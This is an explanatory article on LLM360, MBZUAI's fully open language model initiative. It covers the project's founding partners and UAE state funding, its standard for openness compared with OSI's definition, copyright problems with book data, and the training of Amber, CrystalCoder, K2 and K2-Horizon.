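# LLM360, the fully open language model initiative of MBZUAI, Petuum and Cerebras

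## Who started LLM360 and how it fits into the UAE's AI plans

LLM360 is a project that publishes large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, together with the materials used to make them. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, started it in December 2023 with two American companies, Petuum and Cerebras. Most developers who call a model open release little besides the finished model, so outsiders can download and run it but can't see what text it learned from or how its abilities grew during training. LLM360 aims to release the training text, the code, the logs of the training run and copies of the model saved along the way as well. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) introduced the project in *LLM360* and explained the name as a promise to open models "from all angles".

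The university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) now builds the models. The larger ones are called K2 and are unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The newest family, K2-Horizon, came out in September 2026.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Amber, one of LLM360's first two models, has 6.7 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing anything about how it was made.

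The pieces of text are tokens: whole words or parts of words. Amber works with a vocabulary of 32,000 of them.

The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Amber was pretrained on about 1.26 trillion tokens using 224 graphics processors. At the speed Liu and colleagues reported, about 582,000 tokens a second, this would take 25 days without interruption.

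Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, at least to avoid losing the whole run in a crash. Many developers keep these private, but LLM360 published 360 of them for Amber so that researchers can study the model as it was when a quarter or half trained.

A newly pretrained model can continue text but may not answer questions well. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. The team fine-tuned Amber into a chat model, AmberChat, using eight processors, compared with 224 for pretraining.

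Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and reward instead of ready-made examples. The model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to train "reasoning" models, such as K2 Think (2025), which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Three partners and a supercomputer

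Cerebras (2023) announced LLM360 on 11 December 2023. The project launched with two models, Amber for English and CrystalCoder for English and computer code. According to Liu and colleagues, the project began because developers of the newer and more capable "open" models were disclosing less and less about how they had trained them, so other teams had to rediscover the details themselves.

Petuum, a generative-AI company, supplied many of the people. Of the paper's 28 authors, nine listed Petuum as an affiliation, fourteen listed MBZUAI, and the others worked at American universities. Only Zhengzhong (Hector) Liu, the first author, listed both Petuum and MBZUAI. At the launch he was head of engineering at Petuum and led MBZUAI's language-model team. MBZUAI's blog credited Petuum with releasing the two models "in collaboration with" the university.

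The last author is Eric Xing, a machine-learning researcher who founded Petuum and is president of MBZUAI. The same engineer also ran the work at both organizations, so it is more accurate to think of them as one team with two employers than as two separate institutions that formed a partnership.

MBZUAI also supplied computing, as did Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a dinner plate and sells it as an alternative to Nvidia's processors. Cerebras wanted to show that the chip could train serious models. CrystalCoder ran on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California, that Cerebras had built with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. The two companies had unveiled it in July 2023 as the first of nine they planned to link together (Cerebras and G42, 2023). It reportedly cost more than $100 million (SiliconANGLE, *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer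 to rival Nvidia*, 2023). About half of CrystalCoder's training data also came from Cerebras, in the form of SlimPajama, a text collection it had released earlier that year.

Amber was trained on an in-house cluster of ordinary Nvidia processors, according to Liu and colleagues. Middle East AI News' *New framework for open-source LLMs* mistakenly reported that both of LLM360's founding models were trained on Condor Galaxy 1. The difference matters a little to the question of who was behind LLM360, because G42's money and hardware went into only one of the two models.

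### The Institute of Foundation Models and its two launches

*K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates IFM's founding to May 2025, but Middle East AI News had mentioned the institute a year and a half earlier, when it covered the LLM360 launch.

MBZUAI caused the confusion by announcing the launch of the same institute twice, first on 17 October 2023. In *Innovation accelerated* (2023), the university presented IFM as a hub in Abu Dhabi for building large models, and Xing described its mission as putting the university's research "at the forefront of Generative AI development". The national news agency's report, which ran in Aletihad the next day as *MBZUAI announces new Institute of Foundation Models for generative AI* (2023), also listed managing the risks of such models as an aim. LLM360 followed eight weeks later. By December 2024, the university's web page for the institute, *Institute of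 Foundation Models*, listed LLM360 among its projects.

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) dates from October 2023 and became international with its second launch, held on 22 May 2025 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. The launch added a laboratory in nearby Sunnyvale to the sites in Abu Dhabi and Paris, and MBZUAI (2025) now called IFM a "multi-site initiative". The institute lists Abu Dhabi as its headquarters and the other two sites as research hubs.

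In 2023, LLM360 was a joint venture whose launch post thanked three sponsors. In the May 2025 announcement, MBZUAI presented it as an example of the university's own openness and did not mention Petuum. By September 2026, IFM was releasing K2-Horizon under its own name, and Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) introduced Xing as the institute's founder. The people and the method carried over, but the work now belongs to an institute of an Emirati university.

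### Jais and Falcon are different projects

Abu Dhabi has produced three well-known lines of open models, and it is easy to mix them up.

Jais is an Arabic and English model that MBZUAI, Cerebras and G42 (through its units Inception and Core42) launched in August 2023, four months before LLM360. MBZUAI and Cerebras are also two of LLM360's three founding partners, and IFM has since taken on Jais's further development. But Jais is meant to serve Arabic, which most developers neglect, and it did not come out of LLM360's programme of publishing the whole training process.

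Falcon is less closely connected to LLM360, as it comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a separate research body in Abu Dhabi. It is also an example of what LLM360's founders were complaining about. According to Liu and colleagues, Falcon's developers had disclosed the data mixture and training settings, but not the training code, the intermediate checkpoints or the data in a form ready for training.

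### Whose money

MBZUAI is a product of state policy and is named after Mohamed bin Zayed, the ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. Promotional text for Condor Galaxy, reposted by TechPowerUp, lists the university's founding among the "massive investments" that followed the UAE's appointment of a minister for AI, and describes MBZUAI as G42's research partner. This text is weak evidence on its own. Cerebras provides much stronger evidence, because it had to tell investors who its customers were when it sold shares to the public in May 2026.

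Two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and MBZUAI, provided most of Cerebras's revenue in 2024 and 2025. Cerebras (2026) reported in its prospectus that G42 accounted for 85% of its revenue in 2024. In 2025 G42's share fell to 24%, while MBZUAI accounted for 62% of the $510 million total, or about $316 million. That figure covers everything MBZUAI bought from Cerebras, not just what it bought for LLM360. Few universities could spend that much, and MBZUAI probably could not have done so without state backing.

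Cerebras still got most of its revenue from two customers in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) doesn't name them but puts their shares at 63% and 11%. The larger is almost certainly MBZUAI, because that customer owed 78% of the money customers owed Cerebras at the end of 2025, the same share the prospectus gives for MBZUAI.

Cerebras also told investors that G42 and MBZUAI are "related parties" of each other. Under US accounting rules, the label applies where one organisation controls or can significantly influence the other, or where a third party controls or can significantly influence both. Cerebras did not say which applies here, but either would tie G42 closely to MBZUAI. When LLM360 began, G42's chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

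G42 has since become more directly involved in the models. It launched K2 Think with MBZUAI in September 2025 (MBZUAI and G42, 2025). Four months later, G42 and Cerebras joined IFM in announcing the model's successor, K2 Think V2.

None of this shows that anyone in government chooses what LLM360 publishes. But it does mean that the three partners were never independent endorsers of one another. Cerebras has earned most of its recent income from MBZUAI and an MBZUAI affiliate.

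### What the UAE wants from open models

The stated purposes have changed in emphasis over three years. At IFM's first launch, MBZUAI spoke of cementing the country's leadership in generative AI. At the second, it tied the institute to the UAE's long-term plan to diversify its economy away from oil. In January 2026, MBZUAI (2026) and its partners called K2 Think V2 a "major milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty". These statements come from a state-backed university and the companies around it, not from ministers, but they are probably close to official policy.

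The claim of sovereignty makes sense if it means independence from suppliers, even though anyone in the world may copy the model's ingredients. A country that has only downloaded someone else's weights can run that model but cannot rebuild it, and it depends on the developer to keep releasing new ones. If its own researchers have the data, code and know-how, it can train a model from scratch. The UAE loses little of that independence by sharing all of this, and it gains attention and goodwill abroad.

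When K2-Horizon came out, Xing told Reuters that IFM wanted to set a "reference point" for what a truly open model release can look like, and to show policymakers that openness and competitive performance can go together. Reuters described the release as part of the UAE's push to become a global AI hub. In *MBZUAI opens Silicon Valley AI lab*, Middle East AI News listed foreign investment, technology transfer and soft power as parts of the strategy behind the Sunnyvale site.

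What this independence does not cover is hardware. The computers behind both founding models used American-designed chips, and one of them stood in California.

### American worries about G42 and chips

This dependence gives the American government influence. American officials have worried that advanced chips sold to G42, or the knowledge that comes with them, might end up in China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, alleging that it had ties to Chinese companies that work with the military. G42 denied this and soon afterwards said that it had sold its investments in China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, which suggested that the American government was willing to accept closer ties with the company in exchange for assurances. In November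 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The connection also caused trouble for Cerebras. The company withdrew its first attempt to go public in October 2025, amid regulatory scrutiny and concern over how much of its revenue came from G42, according to *OpenAI's side chip* by the research firm Sacra. It filed again in April 2026 and completed the offering in May. By then it had a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, which should make the two Abu Dhabi customers a much smaller part of its business in the coming years.

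For now, they are still a large part. Cerebras warned buyers of its shares that a change in the laws that apply to G42, MBZUAI or the UAE would harm its business. Such a change could also affect LLM360. Export rules could determine how much computing power the institute has to train its next model, though they do not stop it from publishing one it has already trained.

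## What "fully open" means and how far LLM360's releases meet it

LLM360 calls a model fully open if its developers publish everything an outsider would need to retrace the training run. Liu and colleagues gave three reasons for this standard.

One issue is data provenance. Without the training text, nobody can trace a model's biases to their source or check whether the data included test questions, which would inflate the model's scores.

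They also wanted others to be able to reproduce their results. Meta had disclosed the mix of sources behind its first LLaMA model, but not the processing code. Outsiders built a replica of the data, called RedPajama, but models trained on it still didn't fully match LLaMA's scores. Similarly, LLM360's Amber has LLaMA's architecture and nearly the same training settings, but is clearly weaker. Liu and colleagues pointed to the missing description of LLaMA's exact data, which is plausible, although Amber's training run also had faults.

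The last reason is collaboration. A researcher who has only the finished model can learn little about how an ability develops during training without paying for a new run.

### Seven things to publish

In 2023 Liu and colleagues compared 16 models on seven items. The table shows their verdicts on three of the models: Meta's Llama 2, Pythia (a set of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI) and LLM360's Amber.

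| Item | What an outsider can do with it | Llama 2 | Pythia | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Rerun the training and look for bugs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration | Copy settings such as the learning rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model checkpoints | Study or retrain a half-trained model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizer states | Resume the run exactly where it stopped | No | Yes | Yes |
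| Data mixture | See which sources went in, and how much of each | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data order | Know which text came before each checkpoint | No | Yes | Yes |
| The data, or scripts to rebuild them | Search the text itself | No | Yes | Yes |

Several of the released items are more useful together. LLM360 split Amber's training data into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint after each, so a researcher can find the chunk that contains a given passage and compare the model just before and after it trained on that chunk.

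Optimizer states are the least obvious item. AdamW, the algorithm that adjusted Amber's weights, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (which measure how the model's error changes with that weight) and one of their squares. It uses both to set the size of the next step. Restarting from the weights alone resets both averages to zero. With Amber's settings, they cover only about the last 10 and 20 steps, so they recover quickly, but the restarted run still differs from the original.

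Meta published little more than the weights of Llama 2. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can examine the weights and fine-tune the model, but they can't search its two trillion tokens of training text for test questions or tell whether odd behaviour came from the data or from a bug.

All seven items on the list concern pretraining, so a developer could satisfy every one and still keep secret the data used to turn the model into a chatbot. The list also omits licences, which determine what people may legally do with the files.

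### LLM360 was not the first

*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) says that LLM360's launch "introduced the foundational definition of a fully open-source approach", but the practice was older. By the 2023 paper's count, four earlier models or model families had all seven items: GPT-J (2021), GPT-NeoX and BLOOM (both 2022), and Pythia (early 2023). Pythia came with 154 checkpoints for each of its models, which ranged from 70 million to 12 billion weights.

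All four, however, had trained on 0.4 trillion tokens or less. Developers training on around a trillion tokens had mostly stopped publishing the full set, and LLM360 revived the practice for models trained at that scale. It also turned the practice into a checklist for assessing other releases. These are real contributions, but smaller than the 2025 wording suggests.

Others soon did the same. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released OLMo in February 2024 with its training text, code, logs and hundreds of checkpoints. With OLMo 3, in November 2025, it also published the data for the later training stages, which LLM360's original list left out. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its checkpoints, training code and data preparation scripts. They excluded text from websites that had opted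 out of AI crawling, even if the text was collected before the opt-out.

### The Open Source Initiative asks for less data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must list their data sources and say where others can obtain them, but they don't have to release data they cannot share. OSI argued that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude useful systems. Critics replied that nobody can really study or rebuild a model without its data.

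There are therefore three standards. An open-weight model such as Llama 2 needs only public weights. OSI also requires the code and a full account of the data. LLM360 asks for the data themselves, in training order, or scripts that rebuild them, along with checkpoints. OSI is stricter than LLM360 on one point, because it requires licences that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

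When OSI tried out its definition on existing models, Amber and CrystalCoder passed, along with Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5. Llama 2 failed.

### Amber and K2-65B

The tick for Amber's optimizer states is wrong. In the same paper's list of problems with the run, Liu and colleagues wrote that they "did not manage to save the optimizer states", so AdamW's averages started afresh every time they resumed training. They suspected that this may have caused the training calculation to stop producing valid numbers on four of the 360 chunks. The team skipped those chunks and reused the first four chunks of the run at the end. They also saved some early checkpoints at lower precision than the weights being trained.

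So nobody can resume Amber's run exactly, and its actual data sequence differs slightly from the 360 chunks in order. These are modest defects, and outsiders know about them only because the team disclosed them. But the table and the paper's conclusion both present the optimizer states as released, which would mislead anyone who read only those parts.

K2-65B, the much larger model that followed in 2024, fell short in other ways. LLM360 wrote on its model card, *K2*, that it had open-sourced "all artifacts". The team had saved 360 checkpoints in the main stage of training and 20 in a second stage. All 20 were available, but Liu, Tan and colleagues reported that only 120 of the 360 were online, because each was more than 100 gigabytes and storage was short. The 2023 paper had promised all checkpoints, though every third one is probably enough for most research.

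The missing data matter more. In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Stage 2 Dataset Table Looks Incorrect, Copied from K2-Chat*, a user pointed out that the checkpoints ran up to number 380 but the data files stopped at the end of the first stage. The team replied that it might have missed uploading the rest, listed the sources, and said that some safety data about UAE culture, used for the chat version, might not be released soon. The list of sources would meet much of what OSI requires, but it doesn't provide the "exact sequence" of training data that the K2-65B paper lists among its released materials.

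### Models trained on the output of closed models

K2 Think, released in September 2025, is the clearest exception to LLM360's standard. IFM built it by training Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, further to reason. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so whatever IFM disclosed about its own training, nobody outside Alibaba can inspect the text from which K2 Think got most of its knowledge. IFM fixed this in January 2026 by building K2 Think V2 on its own model, K2-V2.

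K2-V2 has a subtler version of the problem. IFM pretrained it from scratch, and the K2 Team (2025) promised "complete training data" in *K2-V2*. About 950 billion words of that data are questions and answers that a model from the French company Mistral wrote about documents in the corpus. IFM has published this text, which satisfies the checklist, but Mistral has never said what its model was trained on. If the model introduced a mistake or a partly memorized test question, a researcher could find it in K2-V2's data but couldn't trace it any further.

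Training on text generated by other models has become more common. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic, and IFM generated much of that text with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, two open-weight models whose training data is undisclosed. LLM360's seven items date from when people wrote most training text, and they don't cover the origins of a model used to generate it.

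LLM360's *K2-V2* collection on Hugging Face lists three datasets, one for each stage of training, but calling the release "complete" also takes some interpretation. The pretraining set, TxT360, contains no computer code. Most of the code K2-V2 was trained on came from RefineCode, another team's dataset, so anyone who wants to repeat the run has to get some of the data elsewhere.

### What came with K2-Horizon

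On 4 September 2026, the day after the newest models were released, Cornelißen checked the links and found that Hugging Face refused access to both the pretraining and the mid-training data. Mid-training is a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text. The model card for the 7-billion-weight version described the checkpoints, data and code as already public, while the card for the 375-billion-weight flagship described them as still to come. The page for one of the datasets, IFM's *SFT-Reasoning*, described its contents and folders even though Hugging Face could detect no data files in it.

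By November, IFM had released much of this. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) links to five pretraining datasets totalling 21.6 terabytes, 17 code repositories, logs for 58 training runs, and 380 checkpoints across the six models. This list is IFM's own and was not checked by an outsider downloading the files, but it is far more specific than the September promises. It includes the largest part of what IFM wrote or processed for pretraining.

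IFM doesn't redistribute the public datasets from Nvidia and others that it mixed into its training data, which come to roughly 9.4 trillion tokens as prepared for training. It also withholds another 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual text, including the Arabic corpus assembled for Jais. Outsiders can get Nvidia's datasets from Nvidia as long as they stay online, but the Arabic corpus is probably harder to reassemble.

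For mid-training and all later stages, IFM published the pipelines that generated the data but not the data itself. Rerunning them would take a lot of compute and, because language models normally generate text partly at random, would produce similar but not identical text. So outsiders can't know exactly what data the model was trained on in these stages, or in what order.

The published checkpoints are also a selection. The flagship's first pretraining phase ran for more than 200,000 steps, with a checkpoint at least every 250 steps, or about 800 in that phase alone. IFM has published 68 from the flagship's entire training. Keeping them all would have been very expensive, since each takes up around 750 gigabytes. The inventory doesn't list optimizer states.

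IFM had signalled some of this at launch when, according to a repost of its announcement, it promised "training data or detailed data-construction recipes", with recipes where it could not redistribute the data. The 2023 checklist had also accepted scripts that rebuild the data, so this isn't a complete reversal. But downloading the same web pages is different from using a model to write new ones. K2-Horizon meets LLM360's original standard for part of its pretraining, and something closer to OSI's for the rest. It is still much more open than an ordinary open-weight release.

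### How an independent index rates the models

The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch academic project, assesses models item by item. Its entry on Amber, last updated in April 2026, describes the training data as well documented and openly available and confirms that the 360 checkpoints are available. But it also finds that Amber's model card doesn't explain intended uses or limitations, and that the description of the dataset omits who funded it, how representative it is and its legal status.

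The index's entry for K2 Think V2, titled *K2*, is less detailed. It links to data, weights and code but records only "some information" about the data. It lists a blog post in place of a technical paper, and its one-line description calls the model "open-weights". It lists the code and models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and describes the licensing of the datasets as "complicated".

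### Whose books are in the data?

The licensing of K2-65B's data is complicated. LLM360 released the data under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which Liu, Tan and colleagues explained covers rights over the curated dataset but not its contents. This is like having an anthologist's permission to reuse a selection of poems without having the poets' permission.

Their paper prints a short sample from each part of the data. The sample from the Books part is a Simon & Schuster copyright page, which lists the copyright as 2002 by Charles Rosen and says "All rights reserved". The book is almost certainly *Piano Notes*, by the American pianist Charles Rosen.

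Amber's training data includes the same kind of material. Its 28.9 billion tokens of books came from RedPajama, the replica of LLaMA's training data. Together AI, the company behind RedPajama, described this slice as "a corpus of open books", but RedPajama's technical documentation lists two sources: PG-19, a set of old books from Project Gutenberg, and Books3, about 197,000 books taken from a pirate site. A Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 removed from its main host in August 2023, four months before LLM360 published Amber.

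K2-65B was also trained on RedPajama's books. Its model card lists 80.6 billion tokens of them, about 27 billion repeated three times. CrystalCoder's published data, in LLM360's *CrystalCoderDatasets*, include a folder of books from a cleaned-up version of RedPajama.

Amber's data files hold token numbers instead of words, but this offers little protection because LLM360 explains on the dataset's page how to turn them back into text. The page lists the licence as ODC-By in one place and Apache 2.0 in another, though neither could give anyone rights to the books in the data.

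When LLM360 built its own corpus, *TxT360*, it instead took books only from PG-19, which stops at 1919, and this cut the book total to 2.6 billion tokens (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024). It added American court opinions, patents and records of the European Parliament, which carry little copyright risk. These choices remove the most obvious problem, but about 95% of TxT360 is ordinary web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and most of those pages are under copyright. IFM has released the successor, TxT360-v2, under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with attribution. Again, the licence can only cover rights that IFM holds.

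### Publishing a corpus is riskier than training on one

Copyright law treats copying a work and distributing it as separate acts. A company that trains a model in private makes copies for itself, while a developer that publishes its training corpus gives full copies to everybody. Most of the recent legal victories for AI companies are about private training.

In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic had downloaded pirated collections including Books3, and it later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over two others. Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same court, ruled for Meta on training in *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the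 plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales. He did not dismiss a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

Neither judge considered a university that publishes a training corpus for research. But the argument that won both cases, that training turns books into something very different, doesn't help much when the published files contain the books. LLM360 could argue that it shares the files for research and free of charge, but this looks like a weak defence for publishing complete commercial books.

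European law draws a similar line. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, but not republish them. Owners can forbid this copying, except by research organisations. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court upheld the right of LAION, a German non-profit, to copy a photographer's picture while compiling an image dataset. However, LAION publishes links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves.

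The EU's AI Act requires much less disclosure than LLM360 calls for. Since August 2025, developers who offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements but not from these two. Developers don't have to release their training corpus to comply, and releasing it doesn't excuse copyright infringement.

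Developers therefore have a reason not to discuss their training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit, reported in its blog post *The Common Pile v0.1* that researchers at some companies blamed lawsuits for their inability to publish work on training data. It named LLM360 among the few organisations that still published such work.

One solution is to use only text that anyone may share. EleutherAI and its partners did this in the dataset that the post announced, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models on it that performed roughly as well as the smallest version of Llama 2. The longer training run used two trillion tokens, while IFM used 22 trillion for most of the K2-Horizon models. Nobody has yet shown that openly licensed text can support training at that scale.

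## How the models and datasets were built and how well they perform

LLM360's models have improved greatly since Amber. The newest is competitive with several good open-weight models, though the best open-weight and closed models are still well ahead.

| Model | Released | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | December 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 224 Nvidia A100s |
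| CrystalCoder | December 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 16 Cerebras CS-2 systems |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 480 Nvidia A100s |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | Nvidia H200s |
| K2-Horizon (six models) | September 2026 | 0.9 to 375 billion | 5 to 22 trillion | Nvidia H200s |

### Amber and CrystalCoder

For Amber, the team combined several public datasets without further cleaning. Liu and colleagues reported an average of 45.2 on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 49.7 for LLaMA-7B. On one of them, MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, Amber got 30.8% right, while guessing would get 25%. The smallest of the newer K2-Horizon models gets 44.4% on MMLU with less than a seventh as many weights as Amber.

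Four chunks of data made Amber's training fail wherever the team put them in the run. This suggests that the problem came at least partly from the text itself, not only from the missing optimizer states.

The chat version, AmberChat, raised the average to 49.1. The team trained AmberSafe on pairs of better and worse replies. Its average reached 53.2, mostly because its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 34 to 55.

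CrystalCoder was more of an experiment. Meta had made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on computer code, which made it better at programming but worse at ordinary language. In *CRYSTAL*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by mixing code and ordinary text from the start. The first stage used 345 billion tokens, about 5% of them code, and the second used 927 billion, 63% of them code. A shorter third stage of about 100 billion tokens concentrated on Python and web programming. Training took 37 days in total.

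| Test | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Llama 2 7B | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.7 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 71.6 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 64.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.1 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (writing short Python programs) | 7.4 | 23.9 | 28.4 | 13.1 | 30.1 |

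The model's MMLU score rose from the level of random guessing to slightly above Llama 2's during the second stage. That stage included both code and about 340 billion tokens of ordinary text, as much text as the whole first stage, so this run can't separate their effects.

The third stage improved the model's Python performance, but its scores fell on HellaSwag, GSM8K and writing Bash scripts, the last from 10.8 to 7.0. Tao and colleagues concluded that specialising a model late in training needs a more carefully designed mix of data.

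They also described CrystalCoder as comparable to Llama 2 in language and to Code Llama in programming, although it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and those models on more than 2 trillion. The comparison is roughly fair for programming but generous for language, since Llama 2 scored higher on nearly every language test except MMLU. Researchers at MBZUAI and elsewhere later combined the chat version, CrystalChat, with an image encoder in their work on Web2Code (2024), a large dataset for teaching models to turn screenshots of web pages into code.

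### K2-65B and its 35% saving

Liu, Tan and colleagues reported that K2-65B matched Llama 2 70B with about 35% less computing. The standard rule of thumb gives the same figure, assuming that training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, with 2 to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about 4 to work out how to adjust the weight.

- K2-65B: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations
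- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2.0 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The first stage of K2-65B's training used 35% less compute than training Llama 2 70B, mainly because LLM360 used fewer tokens. Including the second stage, which used 69 billion tokens, reduces the saving to about 32%.

K2-65B did better than Llama 2 70B in mathematics, programming and medicine. Part of this advantage probably comes from the second stage of training, in which 40% of the data was mathematics and 30% was code. The team acknowledged that Llama 3, the successor to Llama 2 that Meta had released in April 2024, performed better than K2-65B.

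The paper is still useful for its account of what went wrong. Hardware failed almost every week, so the team kept four spare servers ready. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, should fall gradually during training, but it sometimes spiked.

Most of these spikes were harmless. The gradients became very large at the same time as the loss, but the training code capped the size of the gradients, so a bad batch of text could shift the weights only a little and the loss soon recovered. A few spikes lasted more than 100 steps and included gradients small enough to fall below the cap, and the model got worse. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint after each of the two major spikes of this kind. It also published checkpoints of the damaged model, which few developers would keep or release.

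### TxT360: repeating good documents on purpose

LLM360 trained K2-65B on datasets that other groups had assembled, because its own corpus, TxT360, wasn't ready. The web part of TxT360 comes from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken over many years. According to Liu, Tan and colleagues and *K2-V2*, the team processed them as follows:

1. It extracted the text from the raw web pages. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, but the team found too many menus and advertisements in it.
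2. It kept pages in English and discarded those from unwanted addresses, such as adult sites.
3. It removed junk lines. Other groups also delete lines that don't end in punctuation, but the team dropped this rule after finding that it excluded more than 16% of documents, many of them acceptable.
4. It discarded whole documents that looked poor, for instance because they contained more symbols than words.
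5. It removed personal details such as phone numbers.
6. It searched all the snapshots together for repeated documents and kept one copy of each. This covered both exact copies and near copies, such as company policies that differ only in the company's name.

The team also compared the web pages with 14 curated sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, to avoid including the same text twice. The version used for K2-V2 has about 6.4 billion web documents and more than 3.5 trillion words.

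Some boilerplate appears millions of times in web crawls, which is a reason to remove repeats. But Hugging Face had found, while building its web dataset FineWeb, that removing repeats across all snapshots could produce a worse model than removing them within each snapshot. Its explanation was that removing them across all snapshots discards a larger share of the good text. Respected articles get reposted, and a page that stays online for ten years appears in many crawls. Deleting the extra copies gives these texts no more weight in the dataset than a page that disappeared after a month.

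TxT360 therefore keeps one copy of each document along with a count of the duplicates found. If a page appeared in 30 snapshots, that number is stored with its single copy, and a developer can choose to train the model on the page several times but on a much-copied legal notice only once. Developers can't tell the two apart from the count alone, so they need other signals too. IFM found that the number of years a document had stayed online was a simple and effective sign of quality.

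The group built a separate mathematics corpus, MegaMath (2025), with about 371 billion tokens. Ordinary text extraction often mangles formulas, so the developers returned to the raw web pages, adapted the extraction to preserve equations and used a classifier to select mathematical pages. They added mathematical code from public repositories and some synthetic text.

### K2-V2: reasoning before fine-tuning

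K2-V2 is slightly larger than K2-65B, but IFM trained it on more than eight times as many tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its pretraining took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times as many as K2-65B's.

IFM introduced worked examples of reasoning during mid-training, along with longer documents, whereas developers often wait until fine-tuning to show a model such examples. IFM wanted the model to be able to plan, make deductions and revisit its mistakes before anyone turned it into a specialised reasoning model.

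Changing the data late in training can undo earlier learning, as CrystalCoder's third stage had shown. IFM considered this one of the risks of mid-training and tried to limit it by choosing the data mix carefully and keeping the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, low and constant.

IFM reported that K2-V2 outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approached Qwen3-235B, a newer and larger model. It also called K2-V2 the strongest fully open model, comparing it with the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 32B. These results were respectable but unremarkable, because Qwen2.5-72B was more than a year old and K2-V2 has over twice as many weights as Olmo.

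### K2-Horizon: less computing, more synthetic text

The K2-Horizon models have 0.9, 3.7, 7, 32, 36 and 375 billion weights. IFM trained the smallest on 5 trillion tokens, the middle four on the same 22 trillion, and the flagship on 15 trillion. IFM started training the flagship before all the data was ready, so it changed the data mix partway through.

The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 192 small networks called experts. A router chooses eight of them for each token, and one more is always active, so each token uses about 23 billion of the 375 billion weights. By an estimate based on those active weights, pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half as many as K2-V2 required. The large improvement over K2-V2 therefore didn't come from a bigger pretraining run, although the estimate leaves out the computation used to produce the synthetic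 text.

A language model asked for a programming exercise a million times tends to produce many versions of the same few exercises. To avoid this, IFM gave its generator a different combination of algorithm, real code, and settings such as difficulty and field of application each time. The algorithms and settings alone allowed about 66 billion combinations, and IFM used them to produce 259 million exercises. *K2-Horizon* reports that 73% of the exercises still ended with "Good luck!", which IFM removed.

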